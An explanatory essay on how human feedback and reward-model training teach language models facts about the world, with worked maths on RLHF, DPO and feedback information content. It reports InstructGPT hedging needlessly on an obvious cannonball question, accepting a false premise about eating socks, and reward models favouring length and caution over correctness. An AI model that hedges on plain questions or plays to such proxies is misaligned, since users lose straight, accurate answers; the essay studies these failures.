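# How human feedback passes knowledge of the world to language models, and where it fails

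## What training on text leaves out and where human feedback comes in

Large language models are computer programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. They learn to do this mostly from existing writing, such as web pages, books and encyclopedias. But people never write down much of what they know about the world, because they learned it by living in it. The companies that build language models also pay people to write, correct and rank answers, which can pass some of this unwritten knowledge to the models, though people disagree about how much.

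*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper in which OpenAI presented its language model GPT-3, reports that the model had special difficulty with questions such as "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" Anybody who has owned a fridge can answer that, so it is odd that a program that had processed far more text than a person sees in a lifetime had trouble with it. The observation was informal, with no count of errors, and GPT-3 did well on some standard tests of physical common sense.

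### How a model learns from text

GPT-3's abilities came from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the procedure. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares this prediction with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) to make that token more probable in that context.

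The cycle repeats over hundreds of billions of words. Nobody has to label anything, because the text contains the right answer at every step. Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so the model's vector for "cheese" reflects the sentences in which people mention cheese. If those sentences rarely describe what happens to cheese in a fridge, training the model to predict text does little to make it get that right.

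### Why people leave out the obvious

How often people write about things doesn't match how often those things happen. Gordon and Van Durme called this mismatch reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared fifteen times as often as "was on time". Phrases like "my eyes" or "her eyes" outnumbered the same phrases with "spleen" by almost four hundred to one, although nearly everyone has both.

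The bias also affects how text represents risks. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and aeroplanes about once every 80 million, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. A program that took frequency in text for frequency in the world would wrongly conclude that flying is more dangerous than riding a motorcycle.

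Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits of good communicators. They follow what the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity, giving as much information as the listener needs and no more, so they don't mention that a man has two legs. They also talk about what interests people, so they mention murder more often than breathing. Gordon and Van Durme add that some knowledge hardly appears in text because people have it before they have language or get it from handling things, such as the knowledge that a solid object keeps its shape or that you cannot grab what is out of reach. The cheese question seems to belong near this category, since a cookbook may often mention melting cheese but never mention cheese that stays firm in the cold.

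Colour made the effect easy to measure. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana", presumably because writers rarely mention a banana's colour when it is yellow. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to rate how often 521 common objects appear in each of eleven colours. They then had text-only models guess the same thing. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the models' guesses scored between 40 and 43 against the human ratings and about 63 against the book counts. The models had learned more about how people write about objects' colours than about the colours themselves. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits a model.

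### What text carries anyway

That conclusion did not hold up well for colour. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models on the same 521 objects. (The octopus in both titles comes from a thought experiment about an octopus that encounters plenty of language but never the land it describes.) Objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, are the most informative test because writers have the least reason to state their colour. For these objects, picking the most frequent colour in the book counts gives the right answer 44% of the time, and the best of the smaller models did no better. The largest GPT-3 reached 82% and the largest version of Google's PaLM 81%.

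Those scores came from prompts with five worked examples. Without examples, GPT-3 fell to 71% and PaLM to 53%, so part of the gain came from showing the models what kind of answer was expected. But as PaLM grew, its answers agreed less with the book counts and more with people's, which is hard to explain as better memorising. Liu and colleagues caution that the book counts covered only short phrases, from a collection that may differ from the models' training text, and that a longer passage might well state an object's colour outright.

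Nine years earlier, Gordon and Van Durme had sketched how a model could get past reporting bias using only biased reports. People rarely state the obvious, but they constantly rely on it. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "the tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them. A program that only counts neighbouring words misses these hints, but they help a model predict how whole passages continue, so training pushes the model to pick them up. Larger models plausibly pick up more of them.

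Language models may learn relations between things from text more easily than facts about any one of them. "Scarlet" and "crimson" occur in similar sentences, as do "north" and "south", and pretraining gives words with similar contexts similar vectors. The vectors can therefore reflect some of the order of colours or the layout of directions, even if no sentence describes it. Liu and colleagues point out that the colour test could not show whether this happens, because a model could match every object to its colour without representing where the colours lie on the spectrum.

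A wrong answer also does not prove that the model lacks the relevant fact. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on everyday questions that contain a distracting detail, typically a number, and depend on an unstated physical requirement. For example, a short distance to the car wash makes walking seem sensible, but the car has to get there too. The models were substantially vulnerable to such traps, and more so when the question contained more numbers. In a group of failures that Wu and colleagues probed further, the models could often produce the relevant common sense when the question was no longer framed in the original way. A rater who corrects such an answer may therefore be drawing out knowledge the model already stores.

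### Pictures have the same gap

Leading models now also train on images and use tools such as web search. Images help with colour. Paik and colleagues found that CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures with captions, recovered the human colour ratings better than the text-only models did, scoring 64 against 54 or 55 after the same amount of extra training.

But people write the captions, and they describe pictures the way they describe everything else. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, note that someone posting a photo is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people in it. They searched LAION, a collection of billions of captioned web images, for words about position, number, time and negation, and checked samples by hand. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions actually describe where things are in relation to each other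 and 1.7% actually give a number of things, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%.

Kamath and colleagues tested open models from 2024 or earlier. On questions about these four matters, models whose training had not deliberately included such material trailed people by an average of 54 percentage points. Extrapolating from models of different sizes, they estimate that CLIP would need an impractical amount of data or number of parameters to catch up. This extrapolation is weak evidence about models built differently, but the reasoning behind it is good, because a larger set of captions reflects the same habits.

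Asking for the missing information did work, because the annotators already had it and had only lacked a reason to write it down. When people writing captions for the same set of images got more demanding instructions, they made two to three times as many statements about number and position. When Kamath and colleagues wrote their own instructions, annotators also supplied statements about time and about what was absent, and further training on such captions improved a model's reasoning.

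### OpenAI's diagnosis

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, lists three concerns about relying on prediction alone. The training objective gives every token equal weight, regardless of its importance. Useful systems such as assistants may need to act towards goals, and prediction is an indirect way to train them to do so. The models also lack a large amount of context about the world because they have no grounding in other areas of experience, such as video or physical interaction. OpenAI expected that scaling up pure prediction would run into limits, and named three promising directions: learning the objective from humans, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (further training in which a model gets rewards for its outputs), and adding other kinds of input such as images.

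That list includes human feedback, but the paper ties "grounding" only to the images. Learning from humans seems more like a remedy for the first two worries, since people can tell a model which parts of an answer matter and what an assistant is for. A later OpenAI description of GPT-3 went further and listed human feedback, along with video and physical interaction, among the "modalities of experience" that the model lacked.

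Human feedback differs from these other sources because it reaches the model through a person's judgment. A video camera records a fridge, and a robot can open one. A rater, meaning a person who writes, corrects, scores or ranks model answers for training, has both seen and opened fridges, and passes on a verdict. The rater draws on grounded knowledge, which is knowledge that rests on contact with the world through perception, action or measurement, but the model receives only more text or a choice between two texts.

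### Three forms of feedback

The verdict can take three forms, and the cheese question serves for all of them.

A demonstration is an answer that a rater writes for the model to imitate. Asked whether cheese will melt in a fridge, the rater might write, "No. A fridge is cold, and cheese melts when it gets warm." The rater doesn't need to know what the model would have answered, so a demonstration can teach the right answer without addressing the model's particular mistake.

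A written correction is a rater's edit of a model's answer, and it shows both what was wrong and what should replace it. For example, if the model wrote that the cheese will melt within an hour, the rater might strike this out and write that it will stay firm.

A comparison is a rater's statement that one answer is better than another, with no reason given. For example, the model produces two answers, one in which the cheese melts and one in which it does not, and the rater picks the second. This takes seconds, and the rater does not have to write anything. But if the better answer is also longer and more polite, the choice does not show that the rater was judging whether the cheese melts.

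With the help of about 40 contractors, OpenAI used demonstrations and comparisons to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. Demonstrations and comparisons change the model's parameters in different ways, and the mathematics of each method determines much of how a rater's knowledge can affect the model's behavior.

### Two questions in one word

OpenAI's remarks use "grounding" loosely, as is common. Coelho Mollo and Millière identify five notions of it in the literature (referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic) and complain that people often conflate them. A discussion of human feedback should separate whether the model gets facts about the world right from whether its words refer to the world at all.

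The question about reference is about what philosophers call referential grounding, the link that makes a word or an internal state about a particular thing. Grounding and accuracy can each occur without the other. A parrot that squawks "cheese melts in the heat" produces a true sentence, though few people would say it is talking about cheese. A small child who insists that cheese melts in the fridge is talking about cheese but is wrong.

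Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models have referential grounding, particularly those trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that rewards a model for answers of the kind raters prefer. They also argue that a model needs neither images nor a body for this. They say explicitly that such grounding would not show that the models understand anything or have any conception of truth. So even if they are right, a model whose words refer to cheese could still give the wrong answer about the fridge. And a model that answers every such question correctly after feedback might do so because its training text was well chosen, so its correct answers would not show that its words refer to anything. Experiments can measure errors before and after feedback, but they can't settle whether the words refer, because that depends on which theory of reference one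 accepts.

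## How a rater's judgement changes the model

When a rater marks one answer as better than another, the mark usually affects the language model indirectly. Developers use many such marks to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT this way. A current textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), still treats that paper's recipe as the canonical one.

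### What the rater does

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), uses a real comparison as its running example. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking the latest sources. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was correct. Making that choice required only the sort of knowledge people pick up from the news.

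OpenAI's contractors made many such choices. Most of the prompts (the questions or tasks given to the model) came from customers trying out earlier versions, and contractors wrote the rest. For each prompt, a contractor saw between four and nine answers, scored each from 1 to 7, and then ranked them from best to worst. One ranking yields many comparisons, since four answers make six pairs and nine make 36. The contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, which produced roughly ten times as many pairs.

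Some of the prompts required everyday physical knowledge. One example from Ouyang and colleagues, modelled on what customers sent to GPT-3, is a multiple-choice question about what happens when you drop a heavy stone from a tree, with "the stone floats" among the options. OpenAI generally told contractors to skip prompts that needed expertise they didn't have. It had chosen the contractors for their sensitivity to harmful content and their agreement with its researchers, without separately testing their general knowledge.

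OpenAI's written instructions told raters to value truthfulness, but how much it counted changed during the project. While contractors were labelling the data used to train InstructGPT, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first, above truthfulness. For the final evaluations, it told raters that being truthful and harmless mattered more than being helpful for most tasks. A model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should point out that she didn't, and "It's not totally clear" was a bad answer.

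### From rankings to scores

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. Where the original layer gives a probability for every possible next token, the new one gives a single number, the reward, for a whole answer. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects these numbers to people's choices:

P(a beats b) = exp(r(x, a)) / ( exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b)) ) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

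Here x is the prompt, a and b are two answers to it, r(x, a) is the reward for answer a, and P(a beats b) is the probability that a rater prefers a to b. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a probability, where exp(z) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. If the two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer's reward is one point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it is two points higher, 88%.

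Training looks for rewards that make the raters' actual choices probable. For each pair it reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was:

loss = −log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) )

where w is the answer that won, l is the one that lost, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model starts out scoring "Jacob Zuma" one point above the Ramaphosa answer. It then gives the rater's actual choice a probability of only 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to push Ramaphosa's score up and Zuma's down. Once Ramaphosa leads by one point, the loss is 0.31 and the push is much weaker.

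The reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself and doesn't show that an answer is true. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by its contractors averaged zero.

OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size of InstructGPT, partly because training a larger one was unstable. To test whether such models learned only the tastes of the contractors they were trained on, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by the others. Two contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the models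 had little room to do better.

### Training against the scores

Before using the reward model, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model could already answer in roughly the right form. OpenAI kept a frozen copy of it as the reference model, and later training was meant not to move the model too far from that copy.

The next stage used about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human labels. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model's parameters. PPO made an answer's tokens more probable if the answer scored better than the model's answers usually did, and less probable if it scored worse. PPO also limited how far a single update could move these probabilities. The model wrote 256,000 answers in total, about eight for each prompt. No rater read them during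 training, so the raters' knowledge could affect this stage only through the reward model's parameters.

Chasing the score alone would ruin the model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best strategy would then be to give the single highest-scoring answer every time. That would be true even of a perfect reward model. A real one also makes mistakes, especially on text unlike the answers it learned from. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and train for the highest value of

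E( r(x, y) ) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where KL(π, π₀) = E( log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) )

In these expressions, y is an answer from the model in training, and π(y|x) is the probability that model gives y for prompt x. The reference model gives the same answer probability π₀(y|x). E is the average over prompts and over answers from the model in training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when the models are identical and grows as the trained model gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The number β controls how strongly training penalises this divergence, and OpenAI set it at 0.02.

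OpenAI found that, even with the penalty, its models got worse at some standard language tests during this stage. Raising β never fully restored their scores on two of them. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked better.

### How far the odds can move

The penalised objective has an exact solution, a formula for the model that would score best on it:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

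Here π* is that best possible model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to 1. An answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs given new evidence. The reference model supplies the starting beliefs, and the reward is the evidence.

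Suppose a model has learned mostly from news written while Zuma was in office, and names Ramaphosa only 20% of the time when asked who South Africa's president is. Suppose also that each right answer earns a reward of +1, each wrong one earns −1, and β is 0.5. The difference in reward, 2, divided by β is 4, so training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e⁴, or about 55. The odds rise from 0.25 (0.20 to 0.80) to about 13.6. The probability of a right answer therefore rises from 0.20 to about 0.93, although the reward never contained the word "Ramaphosa".

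If the right answer starts at a probability of one in a million, its odds again grow 55-fold, but its probability only reaches about one in 18,000. In practice the model would still never give the answer. An answer that starts at one in a hundred ends at about 0.36.

This kind of reweighting is good at choosing between things a model has picked up from different people. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A useful model should be aware of it but shouldn't state it as fact in half of its answers. If the model starts by giving the correct view 50% of the time, the settings above raise that to 98%.

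These results depend heavily on β. With OpenAI's value of 0.02 and the same two-point gap, the odds would grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, enough in theory to make even the one-in-a-million answer almost certain. But the formula describes where training would end if it ran perfectly, and real training can only reward answers that the model writes. With eight attempts at a prompt, a model that is right 20% of the time has an 83% chance of being right at least once. For the one-in-a-million answer, the chance is below one in 100,000, so the reward model would almost certainly never score it. Its probability could rise only as a side effect of training on other prompts.

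Newer algorithms change how far training shifts the odds but keep this limit. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, has the model write several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses the case where rewards only mark answers as right or wrong. As before, training multiplies the odds of a right answer, but the factor now depends on how often the model already succeeds, and is especially large when it rarely does. With β at 0.5, the probability of a right answer rises from 0.20 to about 0.97 after one ideal round. The proof assumes that the starting probability is above zero. If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward minus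 the average is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Learning from the pairs directly

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), by turning the solution above around. If the best model follows from the reward, then the reward also follows from the best model:

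r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The awkward part is Z(x), because computing it means adding up over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward model:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − β log( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) )

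The symbols are the same as before, with w for the answer the rater preferred and l for the one the rater rejected. At the start the trained model equals the reference model, so both inner logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Each step then makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the reference model. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get more weight. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model could degenerate.

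In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. In theory both methods aim at the same best model, but they learn from different text. DPO works through a fixed set of pairs, while PPO scores whatever the model is currently writing. So when a rater prefers an answer written by a person or a different model, DPO increases the probability of words that the model in training might never have produced. If the model that wrote the pairs isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues advise first training the reference model to imitate the preferred answers.

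### How a correction reaches questions no rater saw

Raters cannot cover everything people will ask, so human feedback would pass on very little knowledge if the mark against "Jacob Zuma" affected only questions about South Africa's president. The mark can be expected to affect other questions too, because the reward model is itself a pretrained language model.

The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues shows the effect of a rater's judgement in a simplified version of the training. A pretrained model turns a prompt and its answer into a list of numbers, called features (12,288 in the largest GPT-3), and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. Training then amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the differences between the features of two answers. Each label increases the weight on features that are higher in the winning answer and reduces the weight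 on those that are higher in the losing one, and the new weights apply to every prompt.

Suppose pretraining has given the reward model a feature that tends to be high when an answer fits what people generally write about cold things. A rater comparing answers to the question "Does cheese melt in a fridge?" prefers "it stays firm" to "it melts", and training on that preference increases the weight on the feature. An answer in which butter stays firm in the fridge then scores higher too, even though the rater gave no information about butter, because the label selected a distinction the reward model had already learned in pretraining. The reward model can then apply that distinction to thousands of answers that no rater has read, which is how the correction gets into the language model.

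If the pretrained model has no feature of that kind, the label still increases the weight on some other feature. The Ramaphosa answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious than the bare "Jacob Zuma". A reward model that couldn't distinguish the right name from the wrong one could learn to favour length and caution instead.

This argument rests on simplified mathematics in which training changes only the final weights. Developers usually train the whole reward model, so the features can change too. With enough labels, the model could in principle learn a distinction that it did not learn in pretraining. But a single label seems much more likely to shift the weight on an existing feature than to build a new one.

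InstructGPT's behaviour suggests that a rater's label affects more than the prompt it came from. More than 96% of Ouyang and colleagues' training data was in English, yet the model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about computer code. They didn't measure this, and they picked the prompts they show to illustrate the behaviour.

The same examples include one where hedging, which suits difficult questions, spread to a question with an obvious answer. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 wrote that the ball would bounce off because pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT wrote that there was no way to predict the result accurately, listed the factors, and only then mentioned that the ball might obliterate the pumpkin. OpenAI had told its contractors to reward humility about what one can know. Ouyang and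 colleagues suspect that the contractors tended to prefer answers that hedged, and that the reward model learned this preference.

In another case the model didn't generalize a correction far enough. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training prompts with false premises. Presumably their contractors all knew that people shouldn't eat socks, but few prompts gave them a reason to show it.

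### Putting new words in front of the model

A demonstration works differently, because the person supplies the text. Training on it uses the same kind of loss as pretraining:

loss = −log π(y|x)

where y is now the answer that the person wrote. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.20, the loss is 1.6. If the probability is one in a million, the loss is 13.8. So the rare answer, which reinforcement learning would almost certainly never have found, gets the stronger push here. The model doesn't have to come up with the right name by luck, because the name is in the training text.

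The drawback of imitation is that somebody has to write an ideal answer, which Liu and colleagues note people often find much harder than comparing two answers. Imitation also trains the model on one particular wording, token by token. Lambert points out that preference training works on whole answers and shows the model what to avoid as well as what to prefer. He reports that it generalises far better across subjects.

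If a rater writes a corrected answer, a developer can train the model on it as a demonstration, or pair it with the original answer for DPO. A rater can also explain what is wrong and leave the rewriting to the model. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes one such method. The model gets its first answer and a person's comment on it, and writes several revisions. A scoring function picks the revision that makes the best use of the comment, and the model then trains on the chosen revisions. The comment can contain a fact that the model would not have produced by itself.

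This works only if the model can use the comment. In a simple test, models had to remove offensive words from a sentence. The largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, the version with about 6.7 billion parameters 8.7%, and the two smaller ones about 1%. Models have improved enormously since then, so the low scores are a poor guide to current systems. But they do show that learning from a comment, like learning from a comparison, relies on abilities the model already has.

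### What has changed by 2026

Laboratories still use these methods, but RLHF has become one part of a larger process called post-training. Lambert divides post-training into imitation of good answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last of these, a program checks the answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running the code. Lambert describes preference training as now largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, though it also improves abilities somewhat. DPO and its variants spread widely among openly released models from late 2023. Other models now do some of the comparing and writing of answers that people used to do.

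Computing effort has also shifted toward reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used about 147,000 hours of processor time on reinforcement learning for R1, roughly 5% of what it had used to pretrain the underlying model. Lambert reports that by 2026 a single experiment on how reinforcement learning scales can take 10,000 to 100,000 hours. He has long described post-training as elicitation, meaning it draws out abilities the pretrained model already has, but he now expects that description to hold mainly for lighter training and not for the most compute-intensive models.

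The penalty for moving away from the reference model is also less common now. Lambert notes that many developers who adapted RLHF software for reasoning models turned the penalty off entirely. Without it, the formula that multiplies the old odds by a fixed factor no longer applies, and long training can move a model much further from its starting point. But training still starts from the pretrained model's probabilities and rewards only answers that the model writes.

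## How much a comparison can tell a model

A bit, the standard unit of information, is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Learning that something with probability p is true gives you −log₂ p bits, so you learn more when the truth was less likely. A rater who picks the better of two answers conveys at most one bit on average, and often far less. Whether that is enough depends on how much the model still has to learn.

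### One fact and 1,000 possible answers

Suppose a rater has climbed a lighthouse and counted 417 steps. The model's training text never mentions the lighthouse, and the model gives every number from 1 to 1,000 the same probability.

If the rater writes "417", the model receives log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and nothing remains to learn. If the model guesses at random and the rater marks the guess right or wrong, it usually receives almost nothing. The mark "right" would be worth the full 10 bits, but it comes up once in 1,000 guesses. The mark "wrong" rules out a single number and is worth about 0.0014 bits. On average a mark conveys

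0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits

A model that never repeated a guess would need about 500 marks, on average, to find the number.

A comparison can do better or worse than that, depending on the pair. Say the model offers 500 and 501, and the rater prefers whichever is closer to the truth. Choosing 500 rules out every number above it, which is half of them, so this comparison conveys exactly one bit. Ten comparisons chosen this well would find the number. But random guesses rarely make such a good pair, and many facts have no useful notion of closeness. (It is hard to say which of two wrong names is closer to "Cyril Ramaphosa".)

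A rater who cares only about the exact number has to choose between 250 and 900 on some other basis, such as the wording. Averaged over random pairs, a forced choice like this conveys only 0.002 bits about the lighthouse, less than marking a single guess right or wrong would.

| What the rater does | Average information about the number of steps |
|---|---|
| Writes "417" | 10 bits |
| Picks the closer of 500 and 501 | 1 bit |
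| Marks one random guess right or wrong | 0.011 bits |
| Has to choose between two random guesses, when only the exact number counts | 0.002 bits |

A rater who compares 250 with 900 can't tell the model that the answer is 417, whichever one they pick, because the training loss for that pair contains only those two numbers. If the rater picks 250, training makes 250 more probable, although it is wrong. The label also doesn't show that both answers were wrong, because comparisons reveal only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, as Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) point out in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*

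Some pairs convey much more than others, so Han and colleagues suggest having the model write many answers, which costs little, and paying raters to compare only the most informative pairs. In their experiments, which included film reviews and conversations with an assistant, this method made better use of a fixed number of labels than common ways of picking pairs. In the lighthouse example, it would help only if raters rewarded answers for being close or if one of the answers happened to be right.

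Raters' mistakes reduce the information further. A rater who picks the better answer three times out of four conveys less than 0.2 bits per choice, even when the pair is ideal.

### Ratings, rankings and edited answers

Other forms of feedback can convey more information. A score from 1 to 7, for example, can convey up to 2.8 bits. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) notes that a comparison contains less information than a rating, but that some researchers have found comparisons easier for people to make and more accurate.

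A ranking of nine answers can convey up to 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could, because the ranking's 36 pairs overlap. If A beats B and B beats C, the label that A beats C adds no information. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes rankings as more informative than single comparisons and about as easy to collect. Neither rankings nor single comparisons record how strongly the rater preferred an answer, or why.

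The same survey treats edited answers as a special kind of comparison, which hides how much they differ from ordinary comparisons. If a rater changes 250 to 417, a developer can store the two versions as a pair, with the edited one marked as preferred. The 10 bits are in the text of the edited answer, and the label adds almost no information because anyone could guess which version was preferred.

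How much the model learns from that text depends on the training method. DPO makes the preferred answer more probable, so it can teach the model to write 417. With a reward model, the language model still has to produce 417 itself, and eight random attempts would include it less than 1% of the time. How much a model can learn from a comparison dataset therefore depends heavily on whether the preferred answers came from the model itself or from someone who knew more, and the dataset's size is a poor guide.

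### One number per attempt

In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single reward. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a report by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab on adapting models with less computing power, explains why this limits what the model learns from each attempt.

In the usual algorithms, each update multiplies two things. The first is the change in the parameters that would make the attempt more probable. This depends only on the model and what it wrote, so it contains no information about what the trainer wants. The second is a single number, the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt scored than expected. All the information about the reward comes through this number. If the reward only marks answers right or wrong, it provides at most about one bit per attempt, whether the attempt is ten tokens long or ten thousand, while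 imitating a written answer provides information at every token.

Each attempt or comparison gives a model at most one bit of information, so the totals are small. Thinking Machines Lab trained models on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which comes to at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million attempts, or less than 700 kilobytes. The roughly 330,000 comparisons behind InstructGPT's reward model conveyed no more than 41 kilobytes of human judgement.

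If training conveys so little information, a small change to the model should be able to hold it. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of extra ones. On mathematics problems, the smallest version added about 3 million parameters to a model with 8 billion and did as well as retraining all 8 billion.

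One bit is also the maximum, and training often yields less. A right-or-wrong mark conveys a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. It conveys 0.72 bits at a success rate of 20%, about 0.08 at 1%, and nothing if the model never succeeds.

The philosopher Toby Ord compared these amounts with those in pretraining in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Early in pretraining, a token can convey up to about 16 bits, because the model must choose it from a vocabulary of up to 100,000. Later, when the model predicts most text well, a token conveys perhaps 3 bits. But a model learning to reason through reinforcement learning may write more than 10,000 tokens to receive one bit, and on tasks that take a person an hour or two, it may write a million. Ord estimates that moving from pretraining to this kind of reinforcement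 learning cuts the information available per hour of computing by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Ord cautions that his figures give only the most a model could learn. He adds that partial credit could convey more than one bit per attempt, and that plenty of web text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, isn't worth learning. He suspects that reinforcement learning produces narrower gains than pretraining because it provides less information. Pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, while reinforcement learning mostly improves the skills that developers choose to train.

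His figures are for long tasks that a computer can check. Human comparisons of short answers waste less computing, since a pair of 200-token answers yields its bit after only 400 tokens. People's time is the scarce resource there, which helps explain why developers collect comparisons that take seconds.

### Why so few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning nevertheless works very well, sometimes with almost no room to store anything new. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with about 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only 13 new ones, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 parameters to imitate written solutions raised it to only 83%. With 120 new parameters,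 reinforcement learning reached 95% and imitation 84%.

Twenty-six bytes is 208 bits, enough for about twenty facts like the number of steps in the lighthouse, but far too little to hold the arithmetic and reading skills the problems require. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have stored the necessary knowledge and needed to change only its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

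They argue that the gap between the two methods arises because reinforcement learning provides less information but a cleaner signal. A written solution contains both the correct reasoning and the author's choice of words, without marking which parts matter, so a model trained to imitate it has to use capacity on all of it. A reward conveys at most one bit per attempt, but over many attempts the features that lead to success keep appearing with high rewards, while the effects of irrelevant ones cancel out.

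These results cover only mathematics, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Meta's Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to do as well as Qwen, and barely improved with fewer than five.

The counting argument is compatible with the success of reinforcement learning if the bits from pretraining and the bits from rewards do different things. Most of the information in pretraining helps a model predict exactly how a sentence continues, and only a little of it bears on whether an answer is right. A reward bears directly on what the trainer wants to improve. A few bits from rewards can therefore greatly improve a model that is already close to doing a task, but learning English from scratch this way would take impractically many attempts.

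The same reasoning applies to single facts. A model that already names Ramaphosa 20% of the time needs only 2.3 bits to name him every time, and each right-or-wrong mark on its attempts conveys about 0.7 bits, so a handful of marks could be enough. For the lighthouse, the model needs 10 bits, and each mark initially conveys about 0.011. Feedback on the model's own attempts is therefore far better at bringing out the first fact than at teaching the second, even if a rater is equally sure of both.

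### When judging is easier than producing

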